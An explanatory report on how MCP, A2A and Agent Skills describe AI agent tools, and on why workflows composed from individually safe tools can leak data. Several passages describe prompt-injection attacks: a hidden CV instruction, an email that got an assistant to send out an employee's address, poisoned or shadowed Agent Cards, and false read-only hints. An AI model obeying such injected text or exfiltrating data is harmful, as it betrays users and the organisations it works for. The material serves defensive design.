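# Standards for describing AI agent tools, and the safety of workflows composed from them

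## Agents, tools and the workflows they assemble

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task ends. It acts by calling tools, which are functions outside the model. A tool might read a file, query a database, fetch a web page or send an email the model has written.

An agent receives a tool description for each tool, a machine-readable record of the tool's name, purpose, inputs and outputs. Most tools still belong to the application that uses them. According to *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, such tools account for the vast majority of tool-use traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, now lets an application discover and call tools built by unrelated developers. Another open standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets one agent find another and give it tasks.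 An agent can therefore combine tools from developers who have never heard of each other into a workflow, the sequence or graph of tool calls, and the data passed between them, that carries out a task. Tool descriptions may contain enough information for an agent to use the tools but not enough for anyone to judge the workflow.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in Paris. The host, which is the application that runs the model and decides which tool calls to allow, collected the tool descriptions before the conversation started. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host requests them from each server, a program that offers tools to hosts through the protocol. A sample entry in MCP's *Tools* (2026) has the name `get_weather`, a one-line description of its purpose and a schema with one input, a text string for the location.

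The host then places these descriptions in the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company inserts them into the system message, so they take up room in the context and customers pay for them as input. The user's question comes after them. The model responds with a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, here `get_weather` and "Paris", and stops. Nothing happens outside the conversation until the host extracts the arguments and either runs the function or forwards the request to the server. The host gets back a result, such as a temperature of 25 degrees, and adds it to the conversation. It then sends the descriptions, question, call and result to the model, which either writes its answer or requests another call. This is a while loop that continues as long as the model's output ends in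 a tool request. It stops when the model finishes its answer, refuses or reaches the token limit.

The model receives a tool's description before calling it and the result afterwards, but never the tool's code. If a weather tool also copied every query to a third party, nothing in the conversation would show it.

Since the model can only request tool calls, the host is the natural place to check them. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but hosts are free to design the interaction as they like. Some calls bypass the host. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, where one request can trigger several searches before the application receives any response. The application can read the record of those calls, but usually only after they have run.

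### A call graph that forms at run time

In a conventional program, the programmer decides in advance which functions can call which others, a structure called the call graph. A payroll script, for example, might read a spreadsheet, compute averages and write a report. A reviewer can find any branches in the source code before the script runs.

An agent's model chooses each tool call based on the user's request and the results of earlier calls, rather than following a fixed script. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that the resulting combination of calls depends on the wording of the prompt, retrieved material, partial outputs and the values that tools return, so often nobody knows of an unsafe flow until the workflow runs. OpenAI suggests, as a soft limit, that developers offer a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, but 20 tools already allow 160,000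 different sequences of four calls, even ignoring their arguments. The set of tools can also change, because an MCP server may change its list over time and recent OpenAI models can search for and load more tools during a conversation.

Data usually passes from one tool to another through the model. MCP has no session linking one call to the next, so a server that manages a shopping cart returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to copy into the arguments of the next call. A paragraph that the model has rewritten is much harder to trace to its source document than an identifier, which is easy to follow because it is copied unchanged.

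Some systems leave less to the model. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows that a developer sets out beforehand as a fixed graph, with models working inside the individual steps. Software can extract that graph from the source code and inspect it before anything runs. The paper contrasts these workflows with an agent that organises its work through free-form prompting and may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes an intermediate design in which ordinary code holds the control flow and calls the model only at steps that need reasoning. An open-ended job, such as a search for security flaws, runs as a loop in which the program sets the maximum number of steps and the model decides what to do at each. Even in this design, the call graph unfolds at run time. Fixing more of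 the graph lets people check more of it in advance, but the system can then handle fewer unforeseen requests, and this trade-off seems hard to avoid.

### Policy, source and sink

A policy is the rule that separates permitted effects and data movements from forbidden ones. A workflow is "safe" here if it satisfies the policy. A workflow that is safe in this sense can still do harm if the policy is bad.

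*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The agent has two rules. The first restricts where data may go, keeping event details private to the attendees unless the user confirms otherwise. The second requires actions in a certain order, so that after every update the agent must send one email to each attendee. A user then books an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and sends the notification email that the second rule requires, but it breaks the first rule by disclosing the appointment in that email. No attacker is involved.

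In this case the calendar listing is a source, a place where data enters a workflow, and the email is a sink, a place where data leaves the workflow or takes effect. Security engineers also define these terms from the attacker's side. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines a source as a way to influence the system and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A public web page is a source under both definitions, but a confidential spreadsheet that no outsider can edit is a source only under the first, because it contains secrets but gives an attacker no way to influence the system. One tool can also be both a source and a sink. Fetching a web page brings text into the workflow, but the address the agent requests can carry data out, so OpenAI has built a check that looks for information from the conversation in outgoing links.

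Untrusted sources are dangerous because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in outside content as though its user had written it. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. This can happen because a language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, with no boundary between instructions and data. SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, but developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from executing data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent, and argues for limiting what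 a model can do when an injection succeeds.

The attacks have become less crude. OpenAI describes a 2025 email, written as a routine follow-up on a company restructuring, that asked the recipient's assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the tests on ChatGPT. Newer models resist better, though unevenly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that direct attacks in the chat seldom succeeded against GPT-5.6, while attacks that arrived through tools and external content succeeded more often. OpenAI rates its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a low success rate leaves a risk, because an agent that reads thousands of pages gives an attacker thousands of tries.

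### What people mean by a safe tool

Someone who calls a tool safe may mean that it works correctly, doing everything in its description and nothing else. They may mean that its use is authorised, so that this user is allowed to make this call with these arguments through this agent. Or they may mean that the outcome of the whole workflow is acceptable. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others, since an email tool with no bugs can still send a stolen document.

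The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists failures in which an agent chooses the wrong tool, passes unsafe arguments, trusts malicious output, or composes plausible calls into an unsafe workflow. A careful reviewer could often spot a wrong tool or an unsafe argument by looking at the call in question, but an unsafe workflow may contain no call that looks wrong on its own.

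Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) give perhaps the simplest example in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. A file reader and a web client each pass their own security checks, but together they let an agent read an internal document and post it to an external server. Data can also be mishandled without leaving the organisation. In another of their cases, an agent passes confidential records from a database tool to a planning tool that is cleared only for less sensitive internal data. The planning tool then processes the records without the access controls that confidential data requires. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues distinguish authorising a single call from checking the whole chain, and find that many existing frameworks do the first but largely omit the second.

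The order of tool calls can also matter. In a case study from *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for enforcing security policies on tool use, a database query and an update to a GitHub project are each allowed on their own. The system denies the query followed by the update because database records would flow into the external update. An update made before the query could not have contained those records.

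An outcome can be unacceptable even when each tool is correct and each call is authorised, so inspecting a tool on its own cannot establish that the outcome is acceptable.

### The salary summary

Jiang and colleagues, who built ChainCaps to restrict data as it moves between tools, give an example that contains all of this in four calls. In it, a company asks its agent to prepare an executive summary on pay. The last column of the table gives typical reasons a permission system would allow each call.

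| Call | Tool | What the agent does with it | Why the call is authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file` | Reads the salary spreadsheet | The user may open the file |
| 2 | `fetch_url` | Fetches industry benchmarks from the web | The pages are public |
| 3 | `summarize` | Condenses both into one text | It has no effect outside the workflow |
| 4 | `send_email` | Emails the summary to a wide distribution list | The user may write to the list |

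The workflow breaks company policy because call 4 puts salary data, which is restricted to internal use, into an outbound message. All four tools worked correctly, and the permission system correctly authorised each call under its own rules.

Small changes to the example can change whether it breaks the policy. The policy would have held if the agent had shown the summary to the user on screen and stopped after call 3. It would also have held if call 4 had emailed the summary only to a few people inside the company with a right to the figures, which would have changed one argument but not the tools or their order. A ban on reading files and sending email in the same session would therefore prevent the breach but also block a good deal of legitimate work. Leaving out call 2 would not prevent the breach, since the salaries come from call 1. But an attacker could exploit call 2 by hiding an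 instruction in the benchmark page to copy the summary to another address. The leak would then be theft rather than an accident, though the sequence of calls would hardly change.

Call 3 causes a different problem. After it, all that remains of the salary data may be a sentence saying that the company's engineers earn less than the market rate. A filter that looks for figures from the spreadsheet would miss that sentence. Someone has to decide whether such a sentence still counts as salary data under the policy before any software can enforce that decision.

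A human might catch the mistake. The MCP specification recommends that hosts show users a tool's inputs before the call, partly to prevent accidental leaks. A user who read the draft email closely and knew the rule on pay would stop it. But if the host asked about every call, that user would have to approve three harmless requests first, and Doshi and colleagues warn that excessive notifications lead to habituation and fatigue.

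An automatic check at call 4 has less information. It has the tool's name, the recipients and the text of the message, none of which shows that part of the text came from call 1. Better tool descriptions might supply some of the missing information, but `read_file` opens any file, so its description cannot state in advance that the output is confidential; that depends on the spreadsheet. The description of `send_email` could state that the tool sends data outside the company, but that is true only for some recipients. The author of either description may also be a stranger whom nobody holds to what it says. This leaves open what a description would have to contain, and who would have to check it, before anyone could rule out the outcome of calls 1 to 4.

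## What the standards say about a tool or an agent

Programmers were writing machine-readable descriptions of software long before language models could use them. In OpenAPI, the best-known format for web services, a description lists a service's addresses, the parameters each one takes, the structure of each response and how a caller can log in. A programmer reads it and writes code to call the service. OpenAI kept part of this approach when it added function calling in 2023. The developer supplies a function's name, a sentence about its purpose and a schema for its arguments, written in JSON Schema, a language for defining what data is valid. The model decides when to call the function, but the developer must still write the code that connects the two.

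MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardised the connection. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which now hosts the protocol, MCP's designers had in mind a single application, such as Claude Desktop, connecting to a server on the same machine. Servers now also run remotely and serve many users at once, and in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The core of a tool description has changed much less and still consists of a name, a purpose and a schema.

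### The fields of a tool definition

An MCP definition of an email tool might look like this invented example:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "title": "Send email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
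    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "message_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["message_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

The host calls the tool by its `name`, which should be unique within a server. Two servers can still each offer a tool called `search`, so the Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to tell them apart, for instance with a prefix. A server's name for itself is a poor prefix because another server may use the same name. The `title` and any icons are for display to people.

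The `description` is free text that helps the model decide when to use the tool. In this definition, only the name, title and description show that the tool sends something to somebody. The draft specification that follows the July 2026 version lists the description as optional.

The `inputSchema` defines which arguments are valid. Here a call must have a list of recipients, a subject and a body. The tool's author could add a pattern that accepts only addresses ending in the company's domain, and software could then refuse to send email to any other address. The pattern would still accept a company mailing list with outside members, because a schema can check the characters in an address but not who receives the mail.

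Since July 2026, tool schemas have been able to use the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including conditions. A schema could, for example, require a stated reason whenever an email has more than 20 recipients. Because a schema may come from a stranger, the post on the release candidate by the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) forbids software to fetch parts of a schema automatically from outside addresses. It also recommends limiting the schema's depth and the time spent checking it.

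A schema can also create a data flow. An author can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, which lets network equipment route the request without reading the message. Any proxy that handles the request can then read the value. If the `subject` parameter of `send_email` were marked this way, those proxies could read the subject line of every email. The specification tells authors not to mark passwords or personal data, but a subject line can be confidential without looking like either.

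The optional `outputSchema` describes the structured part of the result. If a tool has one, the server must return data that fits it, and the client is advised but not required to check the data. The `annotations` field holds hints about the tool's behaviour, which a client must treat as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts.

Apart from those hints, the standards have no field for where a tool sends data, whether it keeps a copy, which data it must never receive or what must happen before it runs. A tool's author can write any of this in the description, which the model may take into account but ordinary software cannot enforce.

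### Listing and calling tools

A host creates a separate client for each server to handle that connection. The client can send a `server/discover` request to learn which protocol versions and features the server supports, or request the tool list directly with `tools/list`. In a sample exchange in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the server answers `tools/list` with definitions of a calculator and a weather service. It also gives a caching time of 300,000 milliseconds, so the host can reuse the list for five minutes. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model.

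Composition begins when the host merges tools from different servers into one registry, and only the host can see the combined set. An email server receives no notice in the exchange that a file reader is now in the same registry. In March, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledged that users routinely combine tools from several servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the risk depends on the whole set in use rather than on any single server.

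A server can change its tools, and a client is notified only if it has subscribed to such notices. A server can also offer different tools to users with different permissions. A security team that reviews a tool list therefore sees only what one account could use at the time.

When the model calls `send_email`, the client forwards the call to the server as a `tools/call` request. Because the definition has an output schema, the result contains structured data with the `message_id` as well as text for the model. If the tool does not exist, the server returns a protocol error. If the mail system rejects the message, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag, and the client should pass the explanation to the model so it can correct the arguments and retry. Descriptions, results and error messages all put text from the server into the model's context, so an attacker who controls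 any of them can attempt prompt injection.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

Until July 2026, a client had to open a session with a remote server before calling a tool. It sent an `initialize` request, and the server replied with a session identifier that the client attached to every later request. A company running several copies of a server had to route each client back to the same copy or store the sessions where every copy could read them. The maintainers locked a release candidate without sessions on 21 May, gave implementers ten weeks to test it and published the final version on 28 July.

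Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and normally the client's identity, so any copy of the server can answer it. On remote connections, two HTTP headers repeat the method and the tool name, and the server rejects the request if they don't match its body. A company's gateway can use these headers to block `send_email` for an entire department without reading the request bodies, but the headers don't show whether a particular email contains salary data.

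Servers that need to remember things between calls now rely on handles, such as a shopping-cart identifier that the model copies from one call to the next. The maintainers argue that handles are often more powerful than hidden sessions, because the model can reason about them and combine them across tools. Handles also make it easier to reconstruct a workflow from a log of tool calls, because every call that touched the same cart now contains the same string. Previously, the connection between those calls could be hidden in the transport.

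The model may have read a hostile web page just before it copies the handle. Under the specification's guidance, a server with user accounts should check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. On a server without accounts, anybody who obtains the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire. This is design advice, and a server can ignore it and still conform to the protocol.

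This is the basis for the criticism that the revision leaves security duties to whoever implements the protocol. Another change gives a clearer example. When a tool needs an answer from the user during a call, the server now returns its questions with a string recording its progress, and the client resends the original call with the answers and the string. In the maintainers' example, the question is whether to delete three files. The string is neither encrypted nor signed, and anyone can decode it into a step number and the file names. A server that acted on the returned string without checking it could delete files the user had not approved. The developer has to prevent this, for instance by signing the string.

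The specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, validate results and keep logs. But neither `tools/list` nor `tools/call` gives the client or the server any evidence that the other has taken these measures.

How serious this is depends partly on what a protocol should do, a question that came up on 23 July at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's core protocols. According to *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Jonathan Rosenberg argued that a protocol could provide sessions and still scale across many machines, and took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that a new protocol is needed. Mark Nottingham asked why building such state into the protocol would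 be better than managing it at the endpoints. MCP's maintainers have in effect chosen to manage it at the endpoints. Their revision tightens other parts of security, though. A client must now check which authorisation server issued a response, and it must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. This prevents an attack in which a client confuses two authorisation servers, a particular danger for a protocol in which one client talks to many servers.

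The revision also lets new MCP features start as extensions, which have their own version numbers and apply only when both client and server support them. Long-running jobs are now handled by an extension, as are MCP Apps, which let a server supply a small web interface for the host to display in a sandbox. Tools declare these interfaces in advance, so a host can review them before anything runs. A click in the interface goes through the same consent and audit path as a direct tool call. An extension could also add a fuller description of a tool's effects, but hosts that did not support it would continue to operate without that description.

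The new deprecation policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Roots, which lets a host tell a server which directories to work in, is among the first features deprecated. The suggested replacements are tool parameters, resource addresses and the server's own configuration, so a reviewer who wants to know which files a server may access will have to look in different places for different servers.

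### What an Agent Card contains

A2A covers cases where the program at the other end is itself an agent. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists production uses including Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps.

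An agent introduces itself with an Agent Card, a JSON document that it normally publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents the fields, of which these matter most for safety:

| Part of the card | Contents | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and version | Organisation, website, version of the agent | Whether that organisation really runs the agent |
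| Skills | Name, description, keywords, sample requests, accepted formats | Which tools the agent uses and where it sends data |
| Interfaces | Addresses, message formats and protocol versions, in order of preference | Who else receives what arrives there |
| Security schemes | How a caller authenticates, for example with an API key or OAuth | What the agent does after it has let the caller in |
| Signatures | Optional digital signatures over the card | Whether the contents are true |

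Google Cloud describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", a set of behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed. A listed skill is therefore a claim about what the agent does well. The card for an AI travel agent might list flight booking as a skill and give "Find me a flight to Lisbon" as a sample request, without mentioning that the agent shares passport details with a dozen airlines.

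The security schemes follow OpenAPI's format and have the same limits. They protect the agent from unauthorized callers, but a caller can't use them to judge whether it is safe to send the agent a confidential document.

To delegate work, a client reads the card, chooses the first interface it can use and sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or creates a task, which has a state such as working, completed or failed. The client can poll for the current state, follow it over an open connection or have the agent send updates to a web address. The agent returns the results as artifacts, which may be text, files or structured data.

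### What a signature on a card proves

A client that fetches a card over the network needs to know whether someone has altered it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, covers the card's structure and its signatures. The provider puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key and attaches the signature. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the card's contents since it was signed, for instance by substituting a different address.

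Signing protects a card's integrity but does not establish identity, as Ghumare writes in the second part of the guide (*A2A v1.0*, 2026). The foundation's announcement is less accurate in saying that signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification". A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this card. To learn who holds the key, the client needs another source, such as a list of keys that its owner trusts. If it just fetches the key from an address given in the card, an impostor can sign a false card with a new key and pass the check.

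Ghumare describes two attacks named by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. A signature stops this if the client knows the real agent's key and accepts only cards signed with it. In context poisoning, the attacker writes instructions into the card's descriptions or sample requests, which then enter the client model's context. A signature does not help if the attacker wrote the card, because the attacker can validly sign it.

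### Agents that hide their tools

In A2A, the other agent is opaque, meaning that the client does not see its tools, memory, model or plan. This helps companies cooperate, because a supplier can offer an agent without revealing how it works and can rebuild it without asking every customer to change their software. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, including direct competitors, and it seems unlikely that all of them would publish their agents' internals.

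The drawback is that nobody outside the agent can check its part of a workflow. Suppose the company in the salary example delegates the summary to a supplier's agent instead of calling `summarize` itself. The company's host could have inspected every call to its own tools and stopped the email. Now it sends the salary data in one message and gets back a finished text. The supplier's agent may have used a local function or posted the data to another company's agent. From outside, both look like a task that moves from working to completed.

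A cautious host would have to treat anything it sends as able to reach any destination, and anything it receives as possibly containing an attacker's text. It could then delegate very little. A less cautious host would rely on the supplier's reputation or a legal contract, which may be sensible but is not a technical check. The problem is worse when two opaque agents work together. If one can read payroll data and the other can email outsiders, a reviewer with both tool lists would see the danger at once, but one with only the agents' cards might see an agent that analyses pay and an agent that drafts announcements.

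Longer chains also put credentials at risk. When an agent lacks a login or an approval it needs, it can pause the task and ask its client, which may be another agent that has to ask its own client. Ghumare points out that every agent in such a chain can read credentials sent back along it, so they should be sent to the agent that asked through a separate channel. The pause does not itself authorise anything, and an agent must not assume that a credential it receives for one interruption covers later messages.

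A2A does allow better statements. An Agent Card can declare an extension and mark it as required, which means a client must understand and comply with it. Suppliers could use an extension to state that their agents never pass customer data to third parties, but the client would have no way to check whether this was true.

### Agent Skills

An Agent Skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. Agent Skills are unrelated to the skills on an Agent Card. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. At first the agent has only the name and description in its context, and it loads the instructions when a request seems to match.

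An MCP definition describes one function, whereas a skill can describe a whole procedure, such as how to prepare the quarterly pay report and which tools to use. Skills are the closest thing in these standards to a description of a workflow. But the procedure is advice to a model, and the model may depart from it. An optional field can list tools that the skill may use without further approval, but it doesn't cover what passes between those tools. For example, a skill that allows both `read_file` and `send_email` has no standard field for prohibiting emails that contain the contents of certain files.

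### Agreement on format and agreement on meaning

Two systems have syntactic interoperability if they agree on the form of their messages, and semantic interoperability if they also agree on what the messages mean. MCP and A2A provide a good deal of the first and rather little of the second. For example, if a weather tool's output schema specifies a number called `temperature`, a value of 30 passes whether it means a hot day in Celsius or a freezing one in Fahrenheit. The tool's author can name the unit in the description, but a schema check does not test whether the server used it.

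Every call in the salary workflow also passes a schema check. `read_file` receives a path, `fetch_url` receives an address, `summarize` receives text, and `send_email` receives recipients, a subject and a body. The check does not distinguish the salary summary from harmless text, because both are strings.

More detailed schemas would not solve this, because a schema tests one message at a time, while the policy on pay depends on where the data came from. Suppose the email contains the sentence "Our engineers earn less than the market rate." If the agent found this in a published article, sending it may be fine. If the agent worked it out from the confidential spreadsheet, sending it breaks the policy. The call to `send_email` can be identical in both cases, so a check based only on the call would have to either allow both emails or block both.

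Extra fields would help only if people agreed on what they meant. A tool could carry a label for sending data "outside the organisation", but tool authors might disagree about whether that includes a subsidiary, a contractor with a company account, or a cloud provider that stores the mail. A2A skills already have this problem. Ghumare notes that they have no formal semantics, only names, tags and examples, so matching a task to an agent requires either a model call or a routing table that the developer writes.

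A language model can usually work out what a tool is for from a description it has never seen before, which is why agents can use strangers' tools without a shared vocabulary. This is often enough for getting work done, but it is a weak basis for a security guarantee because the model can misread the description and an attacker can write it.

### Who sets the standards

The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A. Anthropic gave it MCP when it started in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation. A2A was already a Linux Foundation project and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. Four days earlier, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) had put the new foundation's membership at 247 organisations. The foundation also hosts AGENTS.md, a format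 for giving agents instructions about a software project; goose, a program that runs agents; and agentgateway, which handles routing, policy and monitoring between agents and the systems they use. MCP and A2A remain separate protocols, and sharing a foundation does not give them a shared vocabulary for what tools do with data.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity.

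The IETF held two sessions on agents at its July meeting in Vienna, and the one on 21 July was about discovery. Farrel's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities* (2026), the request for that session, describes systems whose components have to find each other without knowing in advance where the others are or what they can do. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that the group would solve an easy problem resembling the internet's existing name system and had "no plan to solve anything difficult".

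Participants in the session on 23 July considered whether to form a working group on agent communication protocols. In a show of hands, 155 people agreed that the need for interoperability was clear and 30 disagreed. They supported forming a group with the proposed charter by 154 to 51, but only 38 people thought the charter's initial scope was correct, while 124 did not. There were 137 people willing to write or review drafts and 42 willing to implement the result. The counts suggest broad support for a standard but no agreement on what it should cover. They are not binding, and the chairs took the questions to a mailing list.

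One reason for the disagreement was that MCP and A2A already exist. Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate their communities to rebuild on a new IETF layer. Ted Hardie proposed narrowing the work to how context passes between several parties across trust boundaries, which he thought would look less like a replacement for the existing protocols. Such a standard could matter for workflow safety, because a label showing where data came from is only useful if it stays with the data when one company's agent passes it to another's.

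However, the charter put the security of agents' behaviour out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol should at least carry audit signals that applications could use to detect misuse. Suresh Krishnan expected the rules on what an agent may do, and the means of communicating them, to come from the IETF's work on OAuth, the common standard for delegating access. Stephen Farrell was concerned that the authorisation information passing between agents would be very complicated, and saw no proof of concept showing that anyone could handle it safely. Naveed Ihsanullah noted that sessions end and credentials expire, and argued that an audit trail is worth building only if it leads to someone who is responsible for what the agent did.

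## What a tool may claim about its behaviour, and who can rely on it

The optional `annotations` field, added to MCP in March 2025, is the protocol's one standard place for a tool's author to describe how the tool behaves. It holds a display title and four true-or-false hints about the tool's behaviour. Nobody is obliged to make these hints true. The July 2026 revision left all four unchanged.

### The four hints and their defaults

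| Hint | Default | Meaning of `true` | What a host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool changes nothing in its environment | Run the tool without asking the user |
| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool may delete or overwrite things, where a non-destructive tool only adds | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | Retry after a failure |
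| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Treat the result as text an attacker may have written |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. A host that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to retry and reaches the outside world, so an author who forgets the hints causes extra prompts rather than accidents. Some hosts depart from the defaults. According to the guide *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025; updated October 2026), VS Code can ask users to review a tool's results only if the tool's author has explicitly marked it as open-world.

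Honest authors could also set `openWorldHint` differently for much the same tool, because they disagree about whether "open world" means anything outside one machine or only what is outside a company's network. Nuri maintains a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and marks its tools as open-world because those machines are external to the server. OpenAI's guidance for plugins, by contrast, doesn't count a private workspace as open-world just because another company hosts it.

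`idempotentHint` leaves out most of what a host needs for a safe retry. Suppose a tool pays an invoice and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The host doesn't know whether the payment went through. A second call may pay twice, marking the invoice as paid may leave it unpaid, and requesting a refund may return money that was never paid. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe these cases among eight ways a workflow's outside effects can go wrong, and conclude that the hints cannot fully express what a host would need to rule out any of the eight. One remedy is to send the same identifier with both attempts so that the server recognises the repeat, but `idempotentHint` supplies no identifier and no way to check what happened to the first attempt. Nuri found no client that acts on the hint by default.

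### The salary tools with hints

Honest authors might annotate the four tools of the salary example as follows.

| Call | Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | What a host that trusts the hints does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file` | Yes | Does not apply | No | Runs it |
| 2 | `fetch_url` | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | Runs it and treats the page with suspicion |
| 3 | `summarize` | Yes | Does not apply | No, if it runs locally | Runs it |
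| 4 | `send_email` | No | Debatable | Yes | Asks the user first |

The host now prompts the user once instead of four times, and does so before the call that causes the breach. This is a real gain because users quickly tire of prompts. But the prompt would be the same for any other email. It can warn that the tool has an effect and reaches outside parties, but not that the message contains salary data, because no hint includes that information.

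The destructive hint for `send_email` is debatable because MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. An email adds a message to an inbox and deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably mark the tool as non-destructive, even though nobody can reliably take the message back. The open-world hint is true for both `fetch_url` and `send_email`, so it doesn't distinguish the tool that brings text into the workflow from the one that sends text out.

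A host could try to combine the hints. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers gave the example of a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. No hint marks data as private, so a host with only the hints would have to treat every closed-world read as private. Reading the spreadsheet in call 1 would then block the harmless search for benchmarks in call 2. If the agent searched before opening the spreadsheet, the rule would correctly block only the email. But it would also stop an agent from emailing the office a lunch menu it had just read.

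### Whether to believe a stranger's hint

All of this assumes that the hints are true. Hints help a host decide what to do, such as whether to skip a confirmation prompt. But nothing in the protocol prevents a server's author from marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. If a host skips the prompt because of that false hint, it removes the one check that might have saved the files. So a host should ignore hints from servers it doesn't trust.

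Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal and thought annotations would be very useful if they were reliable, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it had no reason to trust. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

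The argument is strongest against claims of safety. An attacker gains little by admitting that a tool is destructive, so a host can usually accept that admission from anyone. But a host that follows the defaults already treats an unmarked tool as destructive, so the admission changes nothing. Only claims of safety can change what such a host does, and it can rely on those only if it trusts the server. Spahr-Summers's question therefore has no very encouraging answer when the server belongs to a stranger.

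The maintainers reply that hints needn't be perfectly reliable if a policy engine, software that applies a company's rules to each call, compares them with other signals. For instance, a host that runs a server in a sandbox that cannot write to the user's disk could skip prompts for tools marked read-only, because a false hint could not make the user lose any files. If a tool named `delete_file` is marked read-only, a host could also block it until somebody has looked at it. In the first example, though, the sandbox protects the files, and the hint only saves the user some prompts. That seems a reasonable but limited use for an unreliable hint.

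The compromise also depends on hosts distinguishing trusted servers from untrusted ones, and the maintainers acknowledge that most clients treat any installed server as trusted. Directories add some scrutiny. Nuri reports that Anthropic's connector directory and OpenAI's plugin review both require annotations, and that such directories reject servers whose annotations don't match their tools. Honest authors can still mislabel a tool by mistake. In version 1 of MCP's Python SDK, an author who writes `read_only_hint` instead of `readOnlyHint` gets no error, and clients receive no hint.

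### How many tools have hints, and how accurate they are

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 locally run servers from MCP's official registry and tried to start each one. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools had none, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how common annotations are. In the random sample, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some, so developers seem to make this choice once for a whole server.

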